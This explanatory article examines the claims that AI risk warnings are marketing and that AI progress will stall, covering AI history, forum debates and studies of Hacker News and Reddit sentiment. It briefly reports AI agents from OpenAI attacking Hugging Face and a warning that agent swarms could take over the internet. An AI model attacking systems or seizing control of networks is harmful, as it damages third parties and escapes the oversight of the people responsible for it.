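# Claims that AI risk warnings are marketing or that AI progress will stall, and how they have fared

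## The two claims and where they came from

The marketing argument and the stall argument are two common replies to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). The marketing argument is that people make or spread such warnings because they serve the commercial or political interests of AI companies. The stall argument is that AI capability has stopped improving or soon will. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the magazine Undark in 2023 that "Doomsaying is great marketing." Constantin (2026) gave a recent version of the stall argument in *Stanford AI100 report* on 10 November 2026, summing up a long-running Stanford study of the field with the words "scaling is hitting limits".

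Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These are mostly large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and use software tools. An AI agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

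The warnings vary widely in severity. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet unless developers add safeguards. The passage appears in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Amodei has also warned about white-collar jobs and about AI that helps people make biological weapons. Someone can reject Hubinger's estimate and still take the hacking warning seriously, though people arguing about the warnings often treat them as if they were all right or all wrong.

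### The AI winters

People who expect a stall have a precedent in the field's early hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, placed the peak of that hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978.

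Funding fell well before then. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a committee reported in 1966 that no useful system was in prospect. Around 1973 the American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI spending, and the British government, relying on a critical report by James Lighthill, ended support for AI research at all but two universities. A second boom came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel discussion in the middle of that boom, where senior researchers used it to urge their colleagues not to promise too much. The AI scientist Patrick Winston had already told *Fortune* in 1982 that scarce funding once left researchers "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston, an insider, was making a good part of the marketing argument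 forty years early.

The AI winters are a weaker precedent than popular accounts suggest. Muehlhauser found that later writers often exaggerate the early optimism. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty. The 1980s boom was mainly about narrow commercial products, so its collapse is weak evidence about general machine intelligence. The winters are good evidence that AI researchers over-promise and that funders lose patience, but whether the present method has a ceiling is a separate question.

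### Criti-hype

People were already making the marketing argument in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and some observers saw the decision as publicity. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by warning about the dangers they imply.

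*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers advertise, gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions. In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley objected that governments could use it to spot dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Merkley meant to oppose the product, but his objection depended on the product working. A rule against that use would do nothing for job applicants or criminal suspects whom the software misjudges, and it would help the makers sell to employers and police.

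Vinsel was writing about outside critics of a technology, and criti-hype in this sense requires no bad faith. Its meaning has since shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses the word for exaggerated *self*-criticism by the industry, which Jones treats as promotion. That is an accusation about motive, so it needs different evidence.

### The open letters of 2023 and the first replies

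In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had received money from Elon Musk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics who call risk warnings marketing have since usually pointed to warnings like these from people who sell the technology.

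Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for a critical paper on large language models, and her co-authors answered the March letter within days by pointing to the harm that existing systems were already doing. In April Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the press, collected the more frightening remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* and concluded, "The paranoia is the marketing." Weiss-Blatt borrowed the reasoning from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that alarm about Facebook's power to manipulate people helped the company, since advertisers want that power. In the same way, Weiss-Blatt wrote, a machine that might become superintelligent appeals to investors and recruits. Weiss-Blatt also accused campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no AI product to sell, of making a living from the panic.

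The day after the May statement, a researcher writing in The Conversation added the political half of the argument. Almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was already in published research, so competitors could copy it, and a memo purportedly leaked from Google conceded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. Altman had suggested at the White House that the government issue licences to trusted developers, which would supply the moat. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage.

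Calo's essay made the distraction claim, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing bias, surveillance or job losses. But Calo thought most of the signers were genuinely concerned. *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin*, also published in 2023, in New Lines Magazine, observed that Musk gained publicity from apocalyptic talk but allowed that he "might actually believe it". So from the beginning, careful versions of the marketing argument did not accuse anyone of lying.

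### The return of both claims in 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, took up the argument in 2025. He said on a podcast in May that Amodei kept making headlines from "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". By October Sacks was accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Both remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account.

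The larger wave came in September 2026, two months after AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anticipating the accusation, Coxon added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Amodei then published an essay calling for slower development. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks had suggested somebody "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

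The same day, two writers on the left made much the same charge. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that talk of extinction is a bid for investment and a distraction from present damage. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that the greater threat is what AI companies do to the environment.

The stall argument came back in a more financial form. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had written in 2022 that the dominant approach was hitting a wall, now focuses on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 13 November that AI prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits remained elusive. He grants that the models may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to repay the investment. This differs from claiming that capability will stall,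 since a company can lose money on a model that keeps getting better. The two claims are easy to confuse, and Constantin's article about the Stanford study reports both the limits to scaling and the finding that AI "is not yet paying its way".

### Who makes the claims

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) objected to sorting opinion about AI into two sides. Sceptics have the same complaint. Stiefel recounts in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* that when the journalist Casey Newton criticised AI scepticism in an essay, Marcus protested that Newton had misdescribed his position. At least five groups make one or both of the claims, for reasons that are hard to reconcile.

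**Critics of present harms** include Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna describe how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters in January 2020 because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to footage of a theft. They complain that legislators discuss the end of the world while cases like this continue. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they also deny that language models understand or reason. This goes further than the claim that progress will stall, since it implies there has been little progress toward understanding in the first place. They want regulation aimed at present uses.

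**Technical sceptics** such as Marcus and Yann LeCun doubt the current approach to building AI. LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, regards a language model as a huge memory with good retrieval. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has from text. In the interview behind Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he says that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. That prediction still allows language models to improve a great deal, and other methods to reach human-level AI. Technical sceptics don't necessarily dismiss AI's dangers either. In 2023 Marcus asked whether fearing a flood of machine-made misinformation made him a "doomer", and Weiss-Blatt answered that it did not.

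Financial sceptics, most prominently the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, argue that AI companies cannot earn back what they spend. If the sceptics are right, the money for scaling could disappear much as AI funding did in the 1970s, however capable the models are by then.

**Opponents of regulation** include Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They mostly expect AI to be powerful and want the United States to build it faster. Sacks has called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but insists that companies exaggerate them. He also objects that government testing of new models would slow American firms and give China the lead. Opponents disagree about whether strict oversight would help or ruin the leading labs. Sacks says federal oversight would protect them from competition, while Trump, in his September 2026 posts, asked when the leaders of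 an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them.

If a financial interest discredits warnings about AI, it should also discredit reassurances, because rival companies and suppliers have a stake too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, when Meta favoured open models that anyone could use and stood to lose from licensing. Emad Mostaque, who called licences "a kinda moat", ran Stability AI, a smaller competitor. Jensen Huang, who describes the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Kobie (2026) reported in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* that Trump telephoned Huang on stage at a conference in the week of the "hoax" posts.

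### How the claims relate

Many people hold both claims. Anyone convinced that a language model is only a text predictor will find it hard to believe that an extinction warning is honest, and a sales motive then explains why somebody issued it. But neither claim implies the other. Sacks makes the marketing argument without the stall argument, and someone can expect a stall while believing that every warner is sincere.

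A warning can be both self-serving and true. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings are marketing, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public for the first time. He also says the risks could be as real as the rewards. AI can also do harm even if progress stalls. The software that misidentified Williams has already put an innocent man in custody, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would remain just as capable if no better model followed.

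Much of the argument has taken place in opinion columns, podcasts and social media posts, where these points are easily confused. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tried to reconstruct the sceptics' case and found hardly any scholarly work that developed it systematically. On the warners' side, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) classifies sceptical objections by type of reasoning error, which assumes from the start that the sceptics are wrong.

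It helps to ask why someone gave a warning, whether it was correct, and what effect it had. Evidence about motive comes from private records and conduct, especially conduct that leaves the speaker worse off. Motive matters in judging whether a warning is correct only as far as listeners must rely on the speaker's word. Hubinger's 10 per cent figure rests almost entirely on Hubinger's word, and Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses all such figures as guesswork, so it is reasonable to ask what Hubinger's employer stands to gain. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, so the speaker's interests matter much less in that case.

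Some of the claims are about the warnings' effects. Serazio thinks that warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", so evidence of the speakers' private beliefs could not refute this claim. Big Technology replies that the warnings invite hearings and pauses on data centres just when the companies need growth, so as marketing they would be a "massive failure". Even if that is right, the warnings could still be insincere, because companies do run bad advertisements. The distraction claim is also about effects. Calo bases it on money and attention being finite, and whether extinction warnings really use them up depends on what readers and legislators do after hearing one.

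## How the claims appear on Hacker News, Reddit and other technology forums

Much of the everyday argument about AI warnings happens on a few public forums. Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Sam Altman headed when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Users of the site submit links, vote the ones they like onto a front page and argue in the comments. Reddit hosts thousands of boards, called subreddits, such as r/programming and r/ChatGPT. Lobsters is a smaller forum for programmers, who join by invitation. X, formerly Twitter, has no shared front page, and people argue from their own accounts.

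Good data on the users are scarce. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* that Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated. Hacker News attracts people who already follow technology closely. Its public data feed leaves out dead and flagged posts, according to a comment by the site's moderator, who posts as dang, that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. Users or moderators have buried these posts, often for abuse, so a study that relies on the feed will make the forum look more polite than it is.

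### Counting the negative posts

Zach Perkel, who works on applied AI at the firm Fractal, collected the 24,910 stories that reached the top ten on Hacker News between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. AI accounted for 39 of them in the first quarter of 2019, 174 in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports these counts and the share of AI stories that were negative, which rose from 27 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 36 per cent in the second and 42 per cent in the third, the highest since ChatGPT's release. Over the whole period, 52 per cent of the AI stories were positive, according to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, classified the stories.

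A story can be "negative" without making either the marketing argument or the stall argument. Perkel had started the project after an essay against treating language models as inevitable topped the site, and he described that essay as pretty negative. In the discussion that followed, preserved on the Hacker News mirror Frontpage (2026), one user found only a fair question about whether people want the future that AI's promoters describe. Another complained that Hacker News now treats polite questions as negativity. One user said critics of AI get voted down, and another said anyone who praises it does. Hacker News hides the scores of other people's comments, so neither could prove it.

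*Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026) used an AI model to score top Hacker News posts and comments since 2010 for disgruntled pessimism about AI, making more than 300,000 separate judgements. Pessimism was at a record high in spring 2026 and had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT's release. The pseudonymous developer easygenes built the project partly as an April Fools' joke and wanted to test a private feeling that the forum had become too gloomy. If the score is a total across posts, it would have risen even if the tone had not changed, because Hacker News now discusses AI much more. The AI model may also have judged comments from 2011 and 2026 by different standards.

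The largest academic study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), examined how people reacted to new products, using 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 subreddits about AI companies and their models. A language model classified 38 per cent of the posts that mentioned a single system as negative, 20 per cent as positive and 42 per cent as neutral. On 150 posts that three people also labelled by hand, the model scored 0.82 against their majority verdict, where 1 means no errors.

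Reddit users' opinions depended heavily on the company. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025. For Anthropic, the share fell from 49 per cent in late 2023 to 27 per cent in late 2025, helped by the popularity of its programming tool, Claude Code. Both figures should have risen if users had simply soured on AI or decided it was no longer improving.

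Anger at a new model can also look like evidence that AI progress has stalled when it is about something else. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Dai and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the 4,898 posts on r/ChatGPT in the week after the launch complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least three in ten of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment. These users were upset about losing a companion, so their complaints are weak evidence of whether GPT-5 was more capable.

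The same study covers 137,154 posts from the first three years of r/ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues used a small neural network to find recurring features in the posts, then had a language model name each feature and mark the posts that showed it. Predictions about future capabilities became much rarer, as did discussion of how language models represent knowledge. Dai and colleagues think users came to take improvement for granted. Some of the speculation may also have moved to other boards, as they suggest happened with posts about programming. The decline doesn't mean that users expected a stall, because the category includes both hopeful and gloomy predictions.

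Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) checked their labels more thoroughly in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, a study of 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News discussions of "AI slop", meaning low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. Anthropic's Claude assigned themes to the posts. One of the researchers then checked every label and changed 234 of them, and the final set had 1,603 labels. An unchecked count could therefore be off by a good deal. The most common theme, in 256 posts, was the incentives that reward people for churning out bad work, followed by the limits of the tools, in 227. Sarcasm, which automatic labelling can easily misread, appeared in 155 posts.

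Baltes and colleagues searched for a term of abuse, so they were bound to find hostile posts. Much of the hostility was about coworkers who submit code they don't understand and managers who insist on AI tools. Someone can be angry about both and still believe that AI is improving quickly and that its makers' warnings are sincere. Automatic labels can track the tone of more posts than anyone could read, but someone has to read the threads to find out what people are arguing and whether their arguments are sound.

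### Two threads from April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the BBC published *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, which argues that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the damage AI already does. The Hacker News thread about it, which Frontpage (2026) copied, had 113 comments within about an hour. The first commenter wrote that people should have learned to distrust such warnings when OpenAI thought GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". One reply complained that people keep repeating this example and get it wrong, since OpenAI had been worried about spam, deepfakes and manipulation, and the internet is now full of them. Another noted that later models were basically scaled-up versions of GPT-2. The sceptic judged the warning by what happened when GPT-2 came out, while the people replying judged it by what its successors made possible.

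Several commenters explained how fear might sell AI. One said that managers who hear that AI will take everybody's job stop asking why their programmers aren't working ten times faster. The BBC article had pointed out that McDonald's never announces a burger too delicious to serve, and a user called SpicyLemonZest asked why every industry doesn't frighten its customers if doing so works so well. Others replied that few companies make anything that could plausibly end the world, and that buyers want a dangerous tool because they want the power. SpicyLemonZest answered that anyone who accepts that AI could end the world agrees with the companies and disagrees with the BBC's own experts, who deny it. A sceptic can still say that buyers only *believe* in the danger, but then has to show that the danger is unreal, which the sales motive doesn't prove.

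Some commenters explained the warnings by motives unrelated to customers. One suggested that Altman had to take the risks seriously because many of the researchers he wanted to hire did, and thought Amodei was more of a true believer. Another found it easier to believe that the companies meant what they said, and credited Amodei with predicting in early 2025 that AI would write nearly all code in 2026. Estimates in the replies of AI's share of all code ranged from under 10 per cent to far higher, with some teams said to be at 100 per cent, but nobody gave any data.

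The most specific objection came from tptacek. The BBC article had quoted a critic who doubted the claims about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. According to tptacek, security people overwhelmingly expected leading models to uncover a flood of serious flaws, and disagreed only about whether Mythos was a big step beyond other recent models. This is one person's account of a profession, but unlike most of the thread, it addresses whether the warning was correct.

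An earlier thread, from 10 April, discussed a Quanta Magazine article called *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* In the copy at Frontpage (2026), one commenter remarked that "It's going to take all your jobs" is a poor slogan for the general public. Another replied that the customers are not the public but executives who would like to employ fewer people, and called the message "direct CEO to CEO marketing". This is a better argument than the claim that fear sells to everyone, and it implies that companies will talk about job losses mainly to employers. It does less to explain warnings of extinction, because extinction would threaten executives as well.

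Someone else in the thread thought the aim was regulatory capture, and another listed several motives, including that fear of China winning helps American companies escape regulation and that fear also helps them impose regulation on their competitors. A company might well want both, but lobbying for or against regulation can't be evidence for a theory that accounts for either. The bluntest reply was "They are being honest and you don't want to deal with the implications". That is no better supported, since the commenter offered no evidence that the companies were honest and accused the sceptics of bad faith instead.

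The Quanta thread also had claims that anyone could check. One commenter said that a language model taught that 3 + 5 = 8 would not know that 4 + 5 = 9 until it was taught that too. Others correctly replied that even tiny experimental models learn to add numbers they have never seen, and that language models routinely summarise text that is new to them. Another user told a programmer who trusted AI only with tedious jobs and research that this view was a few months out of date, and that AI could now build whole features.

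### "It has not improved in a year"

On the forums, people who argue that AI progress will stall often make claims about the recent past. Ed Zitron wrote in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu found that most of Zitron's past predictions were wrong. Luu then read discussions of Zitron on Hacker News, Lobsters and elsewhere, and believes these included every major one on the first two sites.

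Luu describes a handful of standard defences of Zitron. The most common is that critics attack his angry style and never deal with his points, although by Luu's account the same threads usually already contained comments that dealt with them. Some defenders answer a refutation by naming a claim it didn't cover. They can always find one, because Zitron's articles are very long and Luu estimates that refuting 90 seconds of one talk would take at least half an hour. Others deny that Zitron ever said language models couldn't improve, or ask why nobody criticises the people who over-promised. Luu answers the last point by saying that other people's mistakes don't make Zitron any less wrong.

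A friend of Luu's noticed another defence of Zitron, that he "isn't wrong, he's just early". That can make sense for a prediction that a company will run out of money, but not for a claim that models have already failed to improve. Some of Luu's readers wrote in to say that models were no better in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024. As a counterexample, Luu describes a program for searching text by pattern, which AI wrote with a few minutes of human attention. Luu thinks it would once have cost millions of dollars in programmers' time.

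This is one hostile critic's reading. Luu had already concluded that Zitron's reasoning was poor, doesn't count how often each defence came up, and relies on other Reddit users' reports that Zitron's subreddit bans people who post evidence of progress. Zitron says he is disliked because other writers resent work as thorough and emotional as his. But Luu has no stake in an AI company beyond ordinary index funds and some small start-up investments, and also checked the other side's work. A list of Zitron's failures posted on r/accelerate, a board for people who want AI to speed up, included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

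Forum users are similarly divided over Gary Marcus. In a Hacker News thread, also at Frontpage, one user claimed that Marcus had always been wrong. Another replied that he had correctly predicted that GPT-5 would arrive late and disappoint. Citing individual predictions does little to settle the dispute, because Marcus can be right about one model's launch and wrong about where the technology is heading.

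### The dispute over Casey Newton's essay

Sceptics have often objected that their opponents respond to the crudest version of scepticism. The best-known case began in December 2024, when Casey Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. The outsiders, who post on social networks and write newsletters, think AI "is fake and sucks". The insiders, who work on AI or study it, think it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the insiders. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and GPT-4's ability to answer the questions Marcus had once used to expose the failings of earlier models. He worried that people who expected AI to fade like other fads would not prepare for the harm it could do.

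Casey Newton presented Gary Marcus as the main source of the outsiders' view, while admitting that Marcus didn't exactly hold it. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that human-level AI will come, though not soon and not from scaling language models alone. He would bet heavily that returns on scaling were diminishing, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and he wanted a global treaty. He also argued that AI needn't be clever to be dangerous, since a program that gets facts wrong can still spread propaganda or pick targets for a weapon. GPT-4 had passed his old tests, but he thought the published questions had probably ended up in its training data.

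In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the media scholar David Karpf argued that Newton had left out the serious harm a faulty product can do once a government has bought it. His example was ShotSpotter, which sells sensors that are supposed to detect gunfire. Early critics worried about surveillance, which assumes that the product works, but by 2024 an audit had found that it was wasting the time of New York's police. In such cases, the useful warning comes from sceptics who say that the product doesn't work.

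Karpf accepted that sceptics had been slow to admit progress, but asked why promoters should be forgiven more readily for their own bad predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf judged a failed prediction more harshly the more money and power stood behind it. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to watch, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether AI will keep improving, because a forecaster's power doesn't make the forecast less likely to come true.

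Other critics objected to Newton's categories or his motives. The educator Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine groups of sceptics in place of one, and Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, was happy to be placed among the technical sceptics, who enjoy finding out what the models get wrong. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* called Newton's essay a broadside from an establishment journalist. Months later, in a post that somebody copied to a Disroot forum, Zitron accused Newton and his podcast co-host Kevin Roose of a "cynical marketing campaign". Critics had first made the marketing accusation against companies that warn about their own products, but Zitron was now using it against a reporter who had taken the warnings seriously.

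Newton wrote a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, and according to Karpf stood by his framing. Marcus answered in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that no sceptic had denied the gains, and that the question was whether they were still coming as fast as they had between 2019 and 2022. Newton's description was unfair to Marcus and Karpf, but fairly close to what some of their allies were saying. Zitron, whom Marcus had named among the sceptics Newton ignored, wrote that same month that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year".

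### Grading old threads with hindsight

One way to get past these quarrels is to go back to old threads and see who was right. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried this in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He took the 30 front-page stories from each day of December 2015 and gave all 930 discussions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking. He asked it to work out what had happened since, pick the most prescient and most mistaken comments, grade individual commenters and score each discussion from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. The run cost about $58 and took about an hour.

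One of those discussions was about the founding of OpenAI, announced on 11 December 2015. It had 1,107 points and 376 comments, and was the only discussion on that day's front page to score 10 in *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025). A companion thread about an article called *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over* scored 9. Fear of AI was therefore part of the company's publicity from the day it began. Karpathy instructed the grader to give prominent topics high scores, and OpenAI had become one of the most prominent companies in the world, so the 10 doesn't mean that the commenters foresaw what would happen. The grader was also OpenAI's own product.

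The grades for individual commenters reflect more than foresight. In the *Hall of Fame* in Karpathy (2025), the model gave a C to someone who had only submitted a link, without making a prediction. It gave a B to a commenter who had correctly said in 2015 that a certain kind of machine learning was not yet as good as people, and it noted that later methods had closed the gap. That commenter had accurately described a limit without predicting whether it would last, as many sceptics on the forums do now. Karpathy congratulated ten commenters for their high grades, including tptacek, who a few months later said in the BBC thread that security researchers were taking the warnings about AI seriously.

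## The marketing argument, premise by premise

People who call AI risk warnings marketing disagree about what the companies are selling and to whom. Four versions of the argument are common, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The best-known version of the argument is that fear advertises the product's power. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, wrote in Fortune in October 2026 that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Software that powerful could presumably also handle routine office work. The journalist Brian Merchant, whom Weiss-Blatt quoted in Techdirt in 2023, thought OpenAI could risk scaring people because it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary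 Stories About AI* (2026) extends the point to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. These resemble the side-effect warnings on a medicine, but companies publish them voluntarily, perhaps because an alarming one is "the best advertising money can't buy".

David Sacks is the most prominent proponent of the second version, that fear leads to rules that favor established firms. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to government approval of new models. The writer Karl Bode shares this suspicion but few of Sacks's other political views. In *Selling You The End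 Of The World*, he argues that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules the executives write, which would burden smaller and foreign competitors but not address surveillance or pollution.

The third version, the distraction claim, is that warnings about future AI harms draw attention away from present ones. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI with tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic, drawing attention to enormous future harms so that present ones look small. Emily Bender made the same complaint in the BBC's April 2026 article about AI companies and fear, describing the companies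 as telling the public to "look over here" and never mind the environmental destruction and the exploited workers (reprinted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

In the fourth version, fear makes the company look like the responsible one. Richard Seymour asks in Jacobin why anyone would build a machine that they think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. His answer is that "The risk is the justification", because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. OpenAI's founders relied partly on this reasoning in 2015, when they set out to compete with Google-owned DeepMind. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay from the debate over a Californian AI safety bill, turns it into a slogan: "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, adds in *AI's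 doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that admitting a weakness makes a speaker more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s.

The second and third versions can both be true if fear brings in strict rules for very advanced models only and keeps regulators away from the rest. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* describes this combination, in which a company appears to call for regulation while avoiding any on the "lesser" technology it already sells. Anyone can check for this by looking at which bills the company supports and which it fights.

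### Do AI companies gain from warnings?

The strongest general form of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that AI is dangerous.
2. That gain explains why the companies and their staff issue warnings.
3. A warning that the speaker's gain explains is no evidence of danger.
4. So the warnings deserve no belief.

The first premise looks doubtful if the people to be persuaded are ordinary customers. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but also paralyses the whole family. Serazio's own research also casts doubt on the premise. Serazio found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency in more than seventy AI commercials, and such adverts offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. The companies' paid advertising therefore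 presents AI as friendly and useful. Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular, which would be surprising if the warnings were a successful marketing campaign.

Investors are a better audience for fear, because they want to own whatever will change the economy. But the evidence that fear has led them to invest is weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction spread. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry.

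Kayser-Bril's tobacco comparison also raises a problem for the marketing argument. Cigarette makers and nuclear power companies played down their dangers because talking about them would have put off customers and invited regulators. If AI executives are just as greedy, proponents of the argument have to explain why those executives publicize the dangers of their products. The best explanation is that cancer adds nothing to the appeal of a cigarette, whereas the ability to break into computers makes a model valuable to security firms as well as dangerous. Like the idea that companies aim job warnings at employers, this hardly explains warnings of extinction.

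The gain from warnings may also change over time. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* (2026) calls the early warnings partly a sales tactic and notes that the executives who gave them are now telling everyone to calm down. So the first premise is true of some warnings, for some audiences, in some years. Anyone using it has to say which warning they mean and who was supposed to pay.

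### Does the gain explain the warnings?

A company can benefit from a warning that its staff would have given anyway. The benefit explains the warning only if the staff would have given a milder warning, or none, without the benefit.

Some warnings fail that test. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the book's website, that they and other researchers were warning about smarter-than-human machines years before today's AI companies existed. They told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and they advised Dario Amodei, before he joined it, against his push to scale up AI models. They also list people with no AI company to promote, including the late Pope and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal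 Trade Commission and in 2023 guessed the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15 per cent.

Critics can answer that these people also stand to gain. *The Psychology of AI Doom* mentions attention, and the chance to sell compliance services once lawmakers have imposed burdens on developers. Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to sell, but so do Bender and Hanna. Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that politicians had an incentive to amplify it in an election season. He is himself a venture capitalist who has invested in some of the largest technology companies. Showing that someone stands to gain is therefore not enough to support the second premise.

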